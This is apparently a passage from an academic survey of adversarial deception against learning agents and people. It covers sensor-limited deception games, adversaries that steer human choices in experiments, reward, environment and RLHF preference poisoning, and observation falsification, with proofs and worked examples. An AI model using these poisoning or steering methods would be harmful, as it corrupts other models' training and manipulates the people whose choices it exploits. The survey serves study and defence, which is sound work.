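The first factor is the target's remaining uncertainty, in bits, about whether the game is in state $s$. The second is how much the target's choice of action matters in $s$. If the target gives a state a probability of 0.1, its uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and if the wrong action there would lose the target 10, the state adds $0.47\times 10=4.7$ to the sum. A state in which all actions are equally good adds nothing, however uncertain the target is about it. Finding the best combination of sensors is hard, so the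 target adds them one at a time, each time choosing the one that reduces the sum most.

Karabag and colleagues first prove that, for a single agent in a fixed environment, if the sum never exceeds $\alpha$, the agent loses at most $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ compared with an agent that sees everything, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This guarantee applies to the game only while the deceiver follows the presumed policy.

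The deceiver can do better by departing from equilibrium play. Karabag and colleagues assume that the deceiver knows the target's sensor readings, so it can work out what the target believes and how it will act. At each step, the deceiver takes the action that is worst for the target, as if both would return to equilibrium play afterwards. They prove that, on average, the deceiver always does at least as well as the equilibrium value.

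The test uses an 11 × 11 grid, where an attacker tries to reach the top row as far as possible from a defender who moves along it. The defender's final reward is minus the horizontal distance between them. At each step, the defender can measure either the attacker's horizontal position or its vertical position, and the reading is exact 70% of the time and otherwise off by one.

With perfect information on both sides, the value of the game to the defender was −0.894. When the defender could use only one sensor at a time and the attacker followed the equilibrium policy, the value averaged −0.958 over 1,000 runs, so limited attention made almost no difference. Against the deceptive attacker, it averaged −2.876. Because rewards are discounted by only 1% per step, this means the attacker typically arrived about three columns away instead of one.

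An equilibrium attacker doesn't move sideways early on, because the defender would have time to follow. The defender therefore spent the first steps watching the vertical position, and the deceptive attacker used them to move sideways. Even when the defender did check the horizontal position, correct readings often failed to change its mind. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 to column 6 and 0.01 to column 7, and the sensor correctly shows 7. If errors go equally often to either side, the probability of column 7 rises only to

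$$\frac{0.7\times 0.01}{0.7\times 0.01+0.15\times 0.99}\approx 0.045.$$

The defender dismisses the true reading as noise.

In 100 randomly generated games, the deceiver again gained from exploiting the target's beliefs, whichever method the target used to choose its sensors. But a deceiver that plans only one step ahead can miss a good deception. In another of Karabag and colleagues' examples, the deceiver first goes left or right. If both parties could see everything, going left would give the target slightly more reward, so the target expects the deceiver to go right. With the one sensor its budget allows, the target then checks whether the deceiver is up or down. In the left half, however, the right response to each reading is the opposite of what the target believes. A deceiver that goes left therefore makes the target choose wrongly for the rest of the game, and no reading ever contradicts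 the target's belief. The one-step planner rejects going left because it assumes that the target will see the state at the next step, but a two-step planner finds this deception.

Karabag and colleagues describe the target's error as confirmation bias, although the target reasons correctly from a false assumption about its opponent. The error resembles a human bias, but the simulations are not evidence that people choose what to watch in this way. The deceiver can also read the target's sensors, which few attackers can do.

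### Adversaries trained to steer people

Experiments on people suggest that modelling their habits helps an adversary. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this without a theory of bias. They trained a recurrent neural network, a program that keeps a running summary of past events, to predict people's next choices in a simple task. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary to steer the network's simulated choices, and tested the adversary on real people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

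*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) provided the first task. A participant repeatedly chooses between two squares and learns after each choice whether it earned a one-cent reward. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares carry a reward. Its goal is to make the participant favour one square, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the session.

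The network learned from 484 people, and the adversary was then tested on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The adversary put rewards on the target square when the participant was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the participant was likely to miss the rewards there. If a participant tended to alternate, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after the participant had tried it and found nothing.

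An adversary trained against a Q-learner steered Q-learners to the target 73% of the time, but steered the network that imitated people there only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for people steered Q-learners to the target only 55% of the time. These cross-tests are the best evidence for modelling the actual learner under attack, although they were simulations. The adversary trained for people did worse against real people than the 76% it achieved against the network. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed, and warn more generally that an adversary can push people into situations for which the network has no training data.

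In the second task, participants pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and received no information about the participant's performance. It placed more of them towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The network learned from the responses of 770 people who saw the symbols in random order. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order.

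The third was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a participant receives 20 units and gives any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee chooses how much to return. Two adversaries played the trustee after training on data from 232 people who had played against random repayments. One was trained to maximise its own earnings and faced 209 people, and the other was trained to make both parties' earnings equal and faced 155. The selfish trustee made high repayments at first, cut them sharply once participants trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than either the fair trustee or the random one, while the fair trustee left the smallest gap between the two parties' earnings.

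A deceiver may not need a trained model to achieve such effects. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) steered 262 people in the two-square task with a hand-designed rule. The target square gave rewards in a regular pattern, at first on every second choice and later at longer intervals, and the pattern stopped whenever the participant tried the other square. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary.

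Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that the rule beat every other entry in a competition. But Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude from the competition that quantitative models work best, and Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from a computational model called CATIE. The two accounts probably concern different parts of the competition. The hand-designed rule reacted to each participant's choices, whereas other entries had to fix all their rewards in advance. The better version of the rule beat the best fixed schedule by somewhere between 3 and 8 percentage points.

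Averages of around 70% also hide large differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to behaviour in the two-square and key-pressing tasks and classified 36% of participants as resistant. They report that participants' behaviour before the manipulation partly predicts how susceptible they will be.

None of these experiments involved burglars or network intruders, and the stakes were low. Participants earned one cent for each reward in the two-square task and for each unit in the investment game. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* mentions a new dataset with built-in "triggers" for cognitive biases in attackers, which would allow a more realistic test.

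### Is exploiting a bias deception?

Zhang and Zhu object that Wu and colleagues rely on human bias. A more basic objection is that an error arising from the target's own bias is not in itself a false belief that somebody caused. Suppose a lottery prints the true odds on every ticket. A buyer may give a 1% chance the weight of 5.8% and buy too many tickets, but the organisers have not deceived him. Kahneman and Tversky themselves distinguish the weight a probability has in someone's decision from what he believes the probability to be, so on their account the buyer can know the odds and still overweight them.

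Wu and colleagues would probably reply that their defender does more than find a biased target, because it deliberately arranges the rewards around that bias to "trick the adversary into thinking that his policy could obtain more rewards" than it does. They define deception as a deliberate attempt to mislead or confuse, and explicitly distinguish their approach from hiding information. They also say that people overestimate small probabilities, which would make the error a matter of belief after all.

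This answers the point about intention better than the point about belief. The defender's optimisation minimises what the adversary earns and has no term for what he expects. In the worked example, both perceived rewards are lower than the true ones, so if they are forecasts, he underestimates both actions and ranks them in the wrong order. The patrols would reduce the adversary's earnings even if he judged everything correctly. Exploiting a bias seems to be deception only when it makes the target's beliefs less accurate than they would otherwise be.

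The two-square task comes closer to meeting this condition. The adversary withholds evidence selectively, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues write that participants came to hold a "false estimate of reality" in which the other square was worse. This error reduced their rewards, as participants who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 on average and the rest found 24.6. The selfish trustee also creates a false expectation, since its early repayments suggest that it will go on repaying. In the key-pressing task, the adversary harms participants without giving them a false belief. They see every symbol as it is and make mistakes because they are tired or have got into a habit. Dezfouli and colleagues built all three adversaries in the same way and rewarded them only for what people did or what the players earned, so the method does not distinguish deceiving people from exploiting their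 fatigue or habits.

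## Misleading a learning agent by falsifying its rewards or environment

Whoever controls what a learning agent experiences in training can largely decide which habits it acquires, whereas a deceiver who exploits people's biases has to take those biases as given. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that learns from its users' reactions. If a user responds to a compliment with feigned anger, the chatbot registers a negative reward and becomes less likely to compliment users. They also mention Tay, a chatbot that a group of Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release.

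Reward poisoning means falsifying a learning agent's rewards. Environment poisoning is a broader term that also covers changes to the transition probabilities. Both take place during training, so an agent that stops learning afterwards keeps the policy it learned under attack.

### Why Q-learning settles down on false costs

Huang and Zhu prove that a Q-learning agent still converges if the false costs are bounded and consistent for each state and action. To the agent, such an attack looks just like a different MDP with costs $\tilde c$ instead of $c$, so it learns the correct Q-values for that MDP rather than the original one.

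The proof looks at what one full round of updates does to a table of Q-values:

$$\tilde F(Q)(s,a)=\tilde c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\min_b Q(s',b).$$

If we apply the update with the false cost to two different Q-tables and subtract the results, the false cost cancels. Only the discounted difference in future costs remains, and this is at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between the original tables. Each update therefore brings any two tables closer together, so only one table can stay unchanged by it. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, Q-learning converges to that table with probability 1. This helps an adversary that wants the agent to adopt a particular policy, because the agent's learning has to converge for that to happen.

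A similar argument limits the damage. Let $Q^*$ be the table the agent would have learned from the true costs and $\tilde Q^*$ the one it learns from the false ones. They differ because the costs differ and because the future values differ, so

$$\|\tilde Q^*-Q^*\|\le\|\tilde c-c\|+\gamma\|\tilde Q^*-Q^*\|,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \|\tilde Q^*-Q^*\|\le\frac{\|\tilde c-c\|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The double bars stand for the largest difference in any single entry. With $\gamma=0.9$, an adversary that changes each cost by at most 1 cannot move any Q-value by more than 10.

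A small change in the Q-values may change the policy if two actions are nearly tied. Huang and Zhu therefore measure the distance $D$ from $Q^*$ to the nearest Q-table that would make the agent choose the adversary's policy. To move the Q-values that far, the adversary has to change at least one cost by $(1-\gamma)D$ or more. They call the set of smaller falsifications the robust region, within which the agent never learns the adversary's policy.

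### The smallest change that works

In the machine example from the first section, with $\gamma=0.9$, gentle running has a Q-value of 60 and hard running 59.3. (The example uses rewards, which only reverses the signs.) Suppose an adversary wants the operator to learn to run the machine hard. The two Q-values differ by 0.7, so at least one must change by 0.35 or more for hard running to have the higher value. The robust region therefore has a radius of $0.1\times0.35=0.035$.

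We can also compute the smallest change that works. Let the adversary add $g$ to the reward for gentle running, $h$ to the reward for hard running and $r$ to the reward for repairs. If the operator always runs the machine hard, the value of the working state satisfies

$$V=8+h+0.9\big(0.5V+0.5(r+0.9V)\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{8+h+0.45r}{0.145}.$$

Hard running is optimal if gentle running offers no improvement, which means $V>6+g+0.9V$. Putting the two together gives

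$$h+0.45r-1.45g>0.7.$$

An adversary that can change only the reward for hard running must raise it by more than 0.7. If it can change all three rewards, it should raise those for hard running and repairs and lower the one for gentle running. Changing each by a little over 0.24 is then enough, since $2.9\times0.241\approx0.7$.

The true minimum is thus about seven times the radius of the robust region. The bound is conservative because false rewards have their full effect on the Q-values, a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, only if they all shift in the same direction, which moves all the Q-values together and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

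### The water reservoir

Huang and Zhu illustrate their results with a hydroelectric reservoir that can be full, at a medium level or low. At each step, a controller opens or shuts the valve that feeds the turbine. When the reservoir is full, shutting the valve risks an overflow and costs 30, while opening it costs −5. At the medium level, shutting it costs 6 and opening it costs −10. Either action costs 0 when the water is low. Negative costs represent income from electricity. The discount factor is 0.8.

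The controller learns from the true costs to open the valve at the full and medium levels and shut it when the water is low. The adversary wants it to shut the valve when the reservoir is full. In that state, shutting has a Q-value of 8.71 and opening has −26.61. Half the difference is 17.66, so the robust region has a radius of $0.2\times17.66=3.532$. Huang and Zhu conclude that an adversary who can change one cost by at most 3.5 can't succeed.

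This is correct but greatly understates how safe the reservoir is. Applying their exact conditions for the learned policy to the same costs and transition probabilities shows that an adversary who can change only one cost would have to change it by more than 35.3, ten times the radius. An adversary who can change every cost would still have to change at least one by 17.66, five times the radius.

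In a version where the overflow costs 9 instead of 30, changing the costs at the medium water level can make the controller open the valve when the water is low, so the reservoir fails to refill. Operators who checked for tampering only at the low level, where the fault appears, would miss it.

Huang and Zhu also consider an adversary that can falsify costs only when the reservoir is full. This adversary can still teach the controller to shut the valve when the reservoir is full and open it at both lower levels, whatever the true costs are at those levels. It reports a very high cost when the reservoir is full, and an even higher one if the valve is also open. The controller then lets water out at lower levels to keep the reservoir from filling. Falsifying costs in a few states may therefore be enough, but this depends on the transition probabilities, which the adversary must know to check.

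Huang and Zhu leave defences to future work. A defender could use the robust region to judge how much tampering an agent can withstand, but would first have to guess which policy the adversary wants.

### Attacks that follow the learner's progress

The attacks Huang and Zhu study are non-adaptive, because the false signal does not depend on what the agent has learned so far. Zhang and colleagues argue that this restriction severely limits the adversary. Their adversary knows the MDP, sees the agent's current Q-values and can change each reward by up to $\Delta$ in either direction. It tries to minimise the number of rounds in which the agent's Q-values disagree with the target policy. They call an attack feasible if the expected number of such rounds is finite.

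If the adversary cares about only one state, the thresholds depend on the gap $G$ there between the Q-values of the best action and the target action. The attack is impossible if

$$\Delta<\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,G$$

and feasible if

$$\Delta>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,G.$$

With several target states, the largest gap determines both thresholds. A stronger guarantee uses the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions anywhere in the MDP. If $\Delta$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$ times this gap, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy in every state.

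For the machine, the thresholds are 0.035 and 0.665. The lower one equals the radius of Huang and Zhu's robust region, but it also rules out adaptive attacks and does not require the agent's Q-values to converge. The theorems do not determine whether an attack between the two thresholds can succeed, and the smallest consistent attack on the machine, at 0.24, falls in this range. The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one for $\gamma=0.9$ and 199 times for $\gamma=0.99$, so the undecided range is very wide for a patient agent.

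The main advantage of adaptive attacks is speed. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five states form a row with a goal at the right end, and the adversary wants the agent to walk into the wall at the left end. A non-adaptive adversary has to wait until the agent reaches the left end by chance. The agent tries a random action only occasionally, so the time it needs to try every action in every state can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive adversary first uses false rewards to lead the agent to the target state, then teaches it the desired action there. If there are several target states, the adversary starts with the most distant one, so that later training doesn't disturb what the agent has already learned.

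Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of steps the adaptive attack needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, provided the adversary has few targets. One term of their bound contains $(|A|/\varepsilon)^k$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $\varepsilon$ the probability of a random action and $k$ the number of target states. With two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, each additional target multiplies this factor by 20, so it reaches 3.2 million for five targets. The theorem also assumes that the limit $\Delta$ is never reached, so a fast attack may need larger falsifications than a slow one. The exponential figure for non-adaptive attacks is an upper bound, so it does not by itself rule out a faster non-adaptive attack.

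Faster attacks are also easier to detect. An adaptive adversary may reward an action in a given state at one time and penalise it in the same state at another, an inconsistency that Huang and Zhu's adversary avoids. But where genuine rewards are noisy, as users' reactions to a chatbot are, inconsistency alone would not prove tampering.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is much better than the others. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap, but this helps only if the adversary cannot also make its falsifications ten times larger.

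Few real adversaries could read an agent's Q-values. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) assume an adversary that knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment behaves. They report that corrupting rewards in a small fraction of training steps still made several standard deep-learning agents learn poor policies in simulated control tasks.

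### Making the adversary's policy optimal

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, look for the smallest change to an environment that makes a chosen policy the best one. Their agent maximises average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, which suits tasks that repeat indefinitely, such as managing a warehouse's stock.

The target policy has to outperform every other policy by a small margin $m$, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and three actions, there are 59,048 other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the adversary needs to check only the target's 20 "neighbours", which differ from it in a single state. If the adversary can change only rewards, each neighbour adds one linear constraint, and the adversary can find the smallest change to the rewards that works by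 solving a convex problem, which always has a solution.

To bound the cost, they ask how far each neighbour is ahead. Suppose the target policy earns an average of $\rho^\dagger$, and the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$ earns $\rho_{s,a}$ and spends a fraction $\mu_{s,a}$ of its time in $s$. To put the target ahead by lowering only the reward for $a$ in $s$, the adversary has to lower it by

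$$\chi(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\;\frac{\rho_{s,a}-\rho^\dagger+m}{\mu_{s,a}}\Big\}.$$

The division is needed because a change in a rarely visited state has to be larger to have the same effect on the average. Measured by its largest single change, the optimal attack is at most the largest $\chi$ and at least $\alpha/2$ times that value, where $\alpha$ measures how much the actions overlap in the states they lead to.

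In the machine example, gentle running earns 6 per step. An operator who always runs the machine hard has it working two-thirds of the time and earns $8\times2/3=5.33$. The difference is 0.67, so lowering the reward for gentle running by slightly more than this makes hard running optimal. Here $\alpha$ is 0.5, which puts the cost of the best attack between 0.17 and 0.67. The exact answer is 0.33, from lowering the reward for gentle running and raising the other two. (The theorem assumes that every policy visits every state, so gentle running would need a tiny chance of breaking the machine, but this hardly changes the numbers.)

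The adversary might instead change the transition probabilities, for example by tampering with a simulator. If hard running breaks the simulated machine less than a third of the time instead of half, hard running earns more than 6 per step in the simulator. An operator trained on the simulator would then run the real machine hard and earn 5.33 per step. Every reward during training would be correct, so checking the meter would not reveal the attack.

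Changing transitions is a harder optimisation problem than changing rewards, and it does not always work. If one action gives a reward of 2 in every state and another always gives 1, changing the transitions cannot make the second action better. Rakhsha and colleagues give conditions under which such attacks succeed. A longer paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), covers an adversary that manipulates both rewards and transitions.

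Their attacks also work on agents that learn as they go. The adversary has to know the true rewards and transition probabilities, but not the agent's learning algorithm. The agent's average shortfall compared with the best policy only has to shrink towards zero, which is a standard requirement for a good learning algorithm. Such an agent will reliably find the best policy in the environment it experiences, and the attack makes the adversary's policy the best one there.

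Rakhsha and colleagues call the attacks stealthy because they change the environment as little as possible. They do not model anyone who tests for tampering, so even a small change could be easy to detect.

### Environments that resist poisoning

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* that some environments resist reward poisoning even when the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm. By contrast, the results above suggest that poisoning almost always works if the adversary can make large enough changes. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear MDPs, in which each action in each state has a list of numerical features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. The agent learns how much each feature matters, so what it learns about one action affects its estimates of others.

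Suppose a machine has a slow, a medium and a fast setting, and the agent assumes that reward is a straight-line function of speed. An adversary can make the agent prefer slow or fast by changing the slope, but it can't make the agent prefer medium, because a straight line never has its highest point only in the middle.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this idea into an exact test. They call an environment attackable if the adversary can make the agent follow the target policy in almost all episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The adversary can achieve this by leaving the rewards of the target policy alone and falsifying only those of other actions. Once the agent prefers the target policy, it rarely takes those actions, so the adversary rarely has to do anything. The test is a convex optimisation problem that looks for false rewards which

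- give the target action the highest Q-value, by some gap, in every state the target policy visits,
- leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged, and
- stay within the normal range for a linear MDP.

The environment is attackable exactly when the largest possible gap is positive. Otherwise it is called "intrinsically robust". An attack on an intrinsically robust environment may still succeed, but the total manipulation required grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes.

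They tested the prediction on three standard simulated control tasks. Since these are not linear MDPs, a neural network first learned an approximately linear representation of each. Because this learning is partly random, the same task could be vulnerable in one run and robust in another. They collected 100 vulnerable and 100 robust representations and trained the agent for up to 20,000 episodes.

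| Task | Predicted vulnerable: adversary reached its goal | Predicted robust: adversary failed to reach its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah (a two-legged robot runs) | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar (a car climbs a hill) | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum (balancing a pole) | 97% | 93% |

The test clearly has predictive value, but the adversary reached its goal in 7% to 12% of the cases that should have been robust. The variation between runs also shows that robustness depends on the learned representation as well as the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that the prediction may not hold for the original environment, so their conclusion that the method accurately predicts attacks "in the original environments" is too strong.

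They also design an attack for an adversary that has to estimate the environment as it goes. Under fairly demanding conditions, the attack's cost grows as the number of episodes to the power of 3/4, so it is about 8 times as high with 16 times as many episodes. If this method finds no attack, a different one might still succeed.

### Keeping the learner uninformed

In the attacks described so far, the agent trusts what it observes in training. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) point out in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* that an agent that knows how the adversary operates may be able to reverse a fixed falsification. If an adversary always makes fragile machines look sturdy and sturdy ones look fragile, an operator who knows this can swap the labels back. Lu, Lai and Xu therefore propose falsifying the transition probabilities at random, so that training reveals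 little or nothing about the true environment.

Suppose the real machine is equally likely to be fragile, so that hard running breaks it half the time, or sturdy, so that hard running breaks it a tenth of the time. The operator trains on a simulator, and the adversary tosses a coin to decide which kind it simulates, so whatever the operator sees, the probability that the real machine is fragile remains 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, gentle running is worth 60 in either case, while hard running is worth 55.2 on a fragile machine and 73.4 on a sturdy one. The operator should therefore run the machine hard. If it is fragile, the operator gets 4.8 less than somebody who knew the truth, so the expected loss, or regret, is 2.4.

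Lu and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this regret. If each possible environment has its own optimal policy and any other policy loses more than $d$ there, then

$$\text{regret}\ge d\,P_e,$$

where $P_e$ is the probability that the best possible guess about the true environment is wrong. In the example, $d$ is 4.8 and $P_e$ is 0.5, so the bound gives the exact answer.

To bound $P_e$ itself, they use Fano's inequality from information theory. If $H$ is the agent's remaining uncertainty in bits and there are $N$ possible environments, then

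$$P_e\ge\frac{H-1}{\log_2 N}.$$

With eight equally likely environments and uninformative training, $H$ is 3 and the simple version gives a lower bound of two-thirds on the agent's error rate, while the true rate is seven-eighths. With two environments, the simple bound is zero. The sharper version in their theorem gives about 0.23, still less than half the true value.

In a simulation with three states and two possible environments, the regret was 3.84, or about 44.3% of what the agent could have earned without the attack. Lu and colleagues also tested random attacks on Q-learning in a small grid world and on a deep-learning agent that balanced a pole. They report that these attacks caused larger losses than deterministic ones.

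No analysis can recover information that the training does not contain, but the proof that the attack is invincible assumes that the agent learns nothing after training. An operator who counted breakdowns on the real machine would soon find out which kind it was. The attack does not require randomness, since an adversary that always simulated a sturdy machine, whichever kind the real one was, would reveal just as little. The limitations that Lu and colleagues list concern planning. When the environment remains uncertain, there may be no policy that is best from every starting state, and their planning algorithm does not always find the best policy even when there is one.

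The victim here also knows how the attack works and assigns each environment the correct probability of 0.5, so it is uncertain but holds no false belief, like the attacker facing uniformly labelled honeypots.

### Poisoned preferences

Some agents learn from human judgements instead of numerical rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an adversary that reverses some of these preferences in a fixed dataset. The victim uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the preferences without first estimating a reward function.

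Their analysis depends on the gradient, which shows how training would adjust the policy's parameters at any point. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the logarithm of each response's probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant. Reversing one preference then shifts the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current parameters.

Training settles where the gradient is zero. To make it settle on a target policy, the adversary therefore needs reversals whose combined shift cancels the gradient that the genuine data produce there. Let $\|g^\dagger\|$ be the length of that gradient. Each reversal shifts it by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a parameter of the training method, so the adversary needs at least

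$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

reversals. For a gradient of length 10 and $\beta=0.1$, this is 50.

Sometimes Yang and colleagues can also certify that no choice of $K$ reversals will work. If $B$ is the length of the largest single shift and $\mu$ the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts (0 if all are at right angles, 1 if two lie along the same line), an exact attack is impossible when

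$$\|g^\dagger\|^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

With $B=1$, $\mu=0.2$ and ten reversals, the right-hand side is 28, so the adversary can't cancel a gradient longer than about 5.3. If $\mu$ were 1, the limit would rise to 10. So a dataset is harder to poison if its comparisons differ in many unrelated ways. Failing the test does not show that an attack exists, and deciding whether one exists is computationally hard in general.

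Yang and colleagues contrast their results with those of Nika and colleagues (2025), who studied adversaries that add new comparisons. In that attack, the number of poisoned comparisons has to grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The bound for reversing comparisons depends instead on the target policy, and fewer reversals are generally needed when the target is close to what the agent would have learned without the attack.

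In one experiment on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both search methods found exactly the right set of seven reversals. Retraining on the altered data produced a policy 0.224 away from the one learned from genuine data and about 0.012 from the target, on the paper's measure of distance between policies.

These figures are of little use for judging how easily an adversary could produce a policy it wanted, because Yang and colleagues chose the seven reversals first and defined the target as the policy they would produce. This guaranteed that a solution existed. For policies that are not log-linear, including ordinary language models, the effect of a reversal generally depends on the current parameters, and the certificates do not apply.

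## Altering what a trained agent observes, and when that is deception

Reward poisoning cannot change an agent's policy once the agent has stopped learning, but an adversary can still falsify the observations on which the policy acts. It might alter a robot's camera images or a car's GPS readings so that the agent takes an action suited to a different state. The false observations cause harm only through the agent's actions.

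### The adversary's own decision process

The first attacks of this kind, from about 2017, adapted a method for fooling image classifiers. The adversary computes and applies the tiny change to the input that would most worsen the agent's choice of action. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, object that this method ignores which states each action leads to. They show that finding the most damaging attack on a fixed policy means solving an MDP in which the adversary chooses the actions.

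The adversary sees the true state $s$ and chooses a false state $\bar s$ to show the victim, within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The victim follows its policy $\pi$ as if $\bar s$ were real. Because that policy never changes, the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

$$\bar T(s,\bar s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\bar s)\,T(s,a,s'),\qquad \bar R(s,\bar s)=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\bar s)\,R(s,a).$$

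The victim chooses its action based on the false state, but the action takes effect in the true state. The minus sign means the adversary gains whatever the victim loses. An adversary with another aim, such as steering the victim to a particular place, would use a different reward.

For example, suppose a machine can be good, worn or broken. Running it earns 10, but turns a good machine into a worn one and a worn machine into a broken one. Servicing it earns nothing and makes it good again. A broken machine must be repaired, which costs 30 and makes it good again. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy is to run a good machine and service a worn one. Starting with a good machine, this policy earns 10 every other step, for a discounted total of $10/(1-0.81)=52.6$.

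The operator follows this policy and trusts a gauge. The adversary can make the gauge confuse "good" and "worn", but it can't hide a breakdown. Its MDP then looks like this:

| True state | Gauge shows | Operator's action | Adversary's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Run | −10 | Worn |
| Good | Worn | Service | 0 | Good |
| Worn | Worn | Service | 0 | Good |
| Worn | Good | Run | −10 | Broken |
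| Broken | Broken | Repair | 30 | Good |

One of the earlier attacks tried to make the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value at each step. In this example, the attack would report a good machine as worn so that the operator services it, because servicing a good machine has a Q-value of 47.4 and running it has 52.6. The operator would service the machine forever and earn 0.

The optimal attack does more damage by reporting a good machine truthfully. The operator runs the machine, the gauge still shows "good" when it is worn, and the operator runs it again and breaks it. The operator earns 10, 10 and −30 in each cycle of three steps, which is worth

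$$\frac{10+0.9\times 10-0.81\times 30}{1-0.9^3}=-19.6.$$

Only one reading in three is false. The adversary lets the operator earn money for two steps because those steps lead to an expensive breakdown.

If the adversary knows the environment and the victim's policy, it can find this attack by value iteration. Otherwise it can use reinforcement learning, which only requires it to observe the states and its own rewards. The main obstacle is that the adversary may have nearly as many actions as there are states to show. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) warn in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that training an adversary directly in this way may become intractable when the state space is large.

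Russo and Proutiere avoided this problem in the video game Pong by describing each image with four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two bats. Their adversary could change one of these numbers by a single pixel. After 500 games of training, the adversary had reduced the agent's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum.

They also tested attacks on the hill-climbing task MountainCar. Their adversary cut the agent's reward by 49.9% on average when it attacked the policy it had trained against, compared with 14.5% for a gradient attack of the same size. In a version with continuous actions, the loss was only 10.4%.

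Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, used the same idea on simulated walking robots. One four-legged robot normally scored 5,687. The strongest earlier attack almost stopped it, reducing its score to 268, and their learned adversary made it walk backwards and score −872. They put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing such adversaries because a neural network trained by trial and error may not find the true optimum.

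*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets an adversary change the state, the observation, the action and the reward, in that order, within every step. The paper combines these attacks into a "meta-MDP" whose states record what has happened so far in the step. The adversary acts four times for each of the victim's steps, so if the victim's discount factor is $\gamma$, the adversary's is $\gamma^{1/4}$, or about 0.974 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

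The meta-MDP is larger than the original, but still manageable. If the original has three states, three observations, three actions and three possible rewards, the meta-MDP has at most $3+9+27+81=120$ states. McMahan and colleagues prove that if the victim's policy is fixed and depends only on its latest observation, an adversary can always compute an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the original problem and the victim's policy.

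### Smoothness, memory and the cost of robustness

A policy is harder to attack if it does not react sharply to small changes in what it observes. Let $\delta$ be the most that a permitted falsification can shift the victim's action probabilities. If $V^\pi$ is the victim's value without the attack and $V^{\pi\circ\chi}$ its value under attack $\chi$, Russo and Proutiere prove that

$$\|V^\pi-V^{\pi\circ\chi}\|\le\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}\big(R_{\max}+\gamma\|V^\pi\|\big),$$

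where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or cost in one step and the double bars again stand for the largest value over all states.

The bound is too loose to be useful for the machine operator. A false reading changes the operator's action with certainty, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound is about 1,550. The rewards lie between −30 and 10, so no attack could lower the policy's value by more than 400, and the best attack lowers it by 72. For a policy of the same value that shifted by at most one percentage point, the bound would be about 15.

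However, a smooth policy may perform worse when nobody attacks it. An operator who ignored the gauge and ran any unbroken machine with probability one quarter would be immune to false readings. But this policy is worth only 12.1, with or without an attack, compared with 52.6 for an operator who trusts an accurate gauge. To perform well here, the operator must treat good and worn machines differently, and the adversary exploits that difference.

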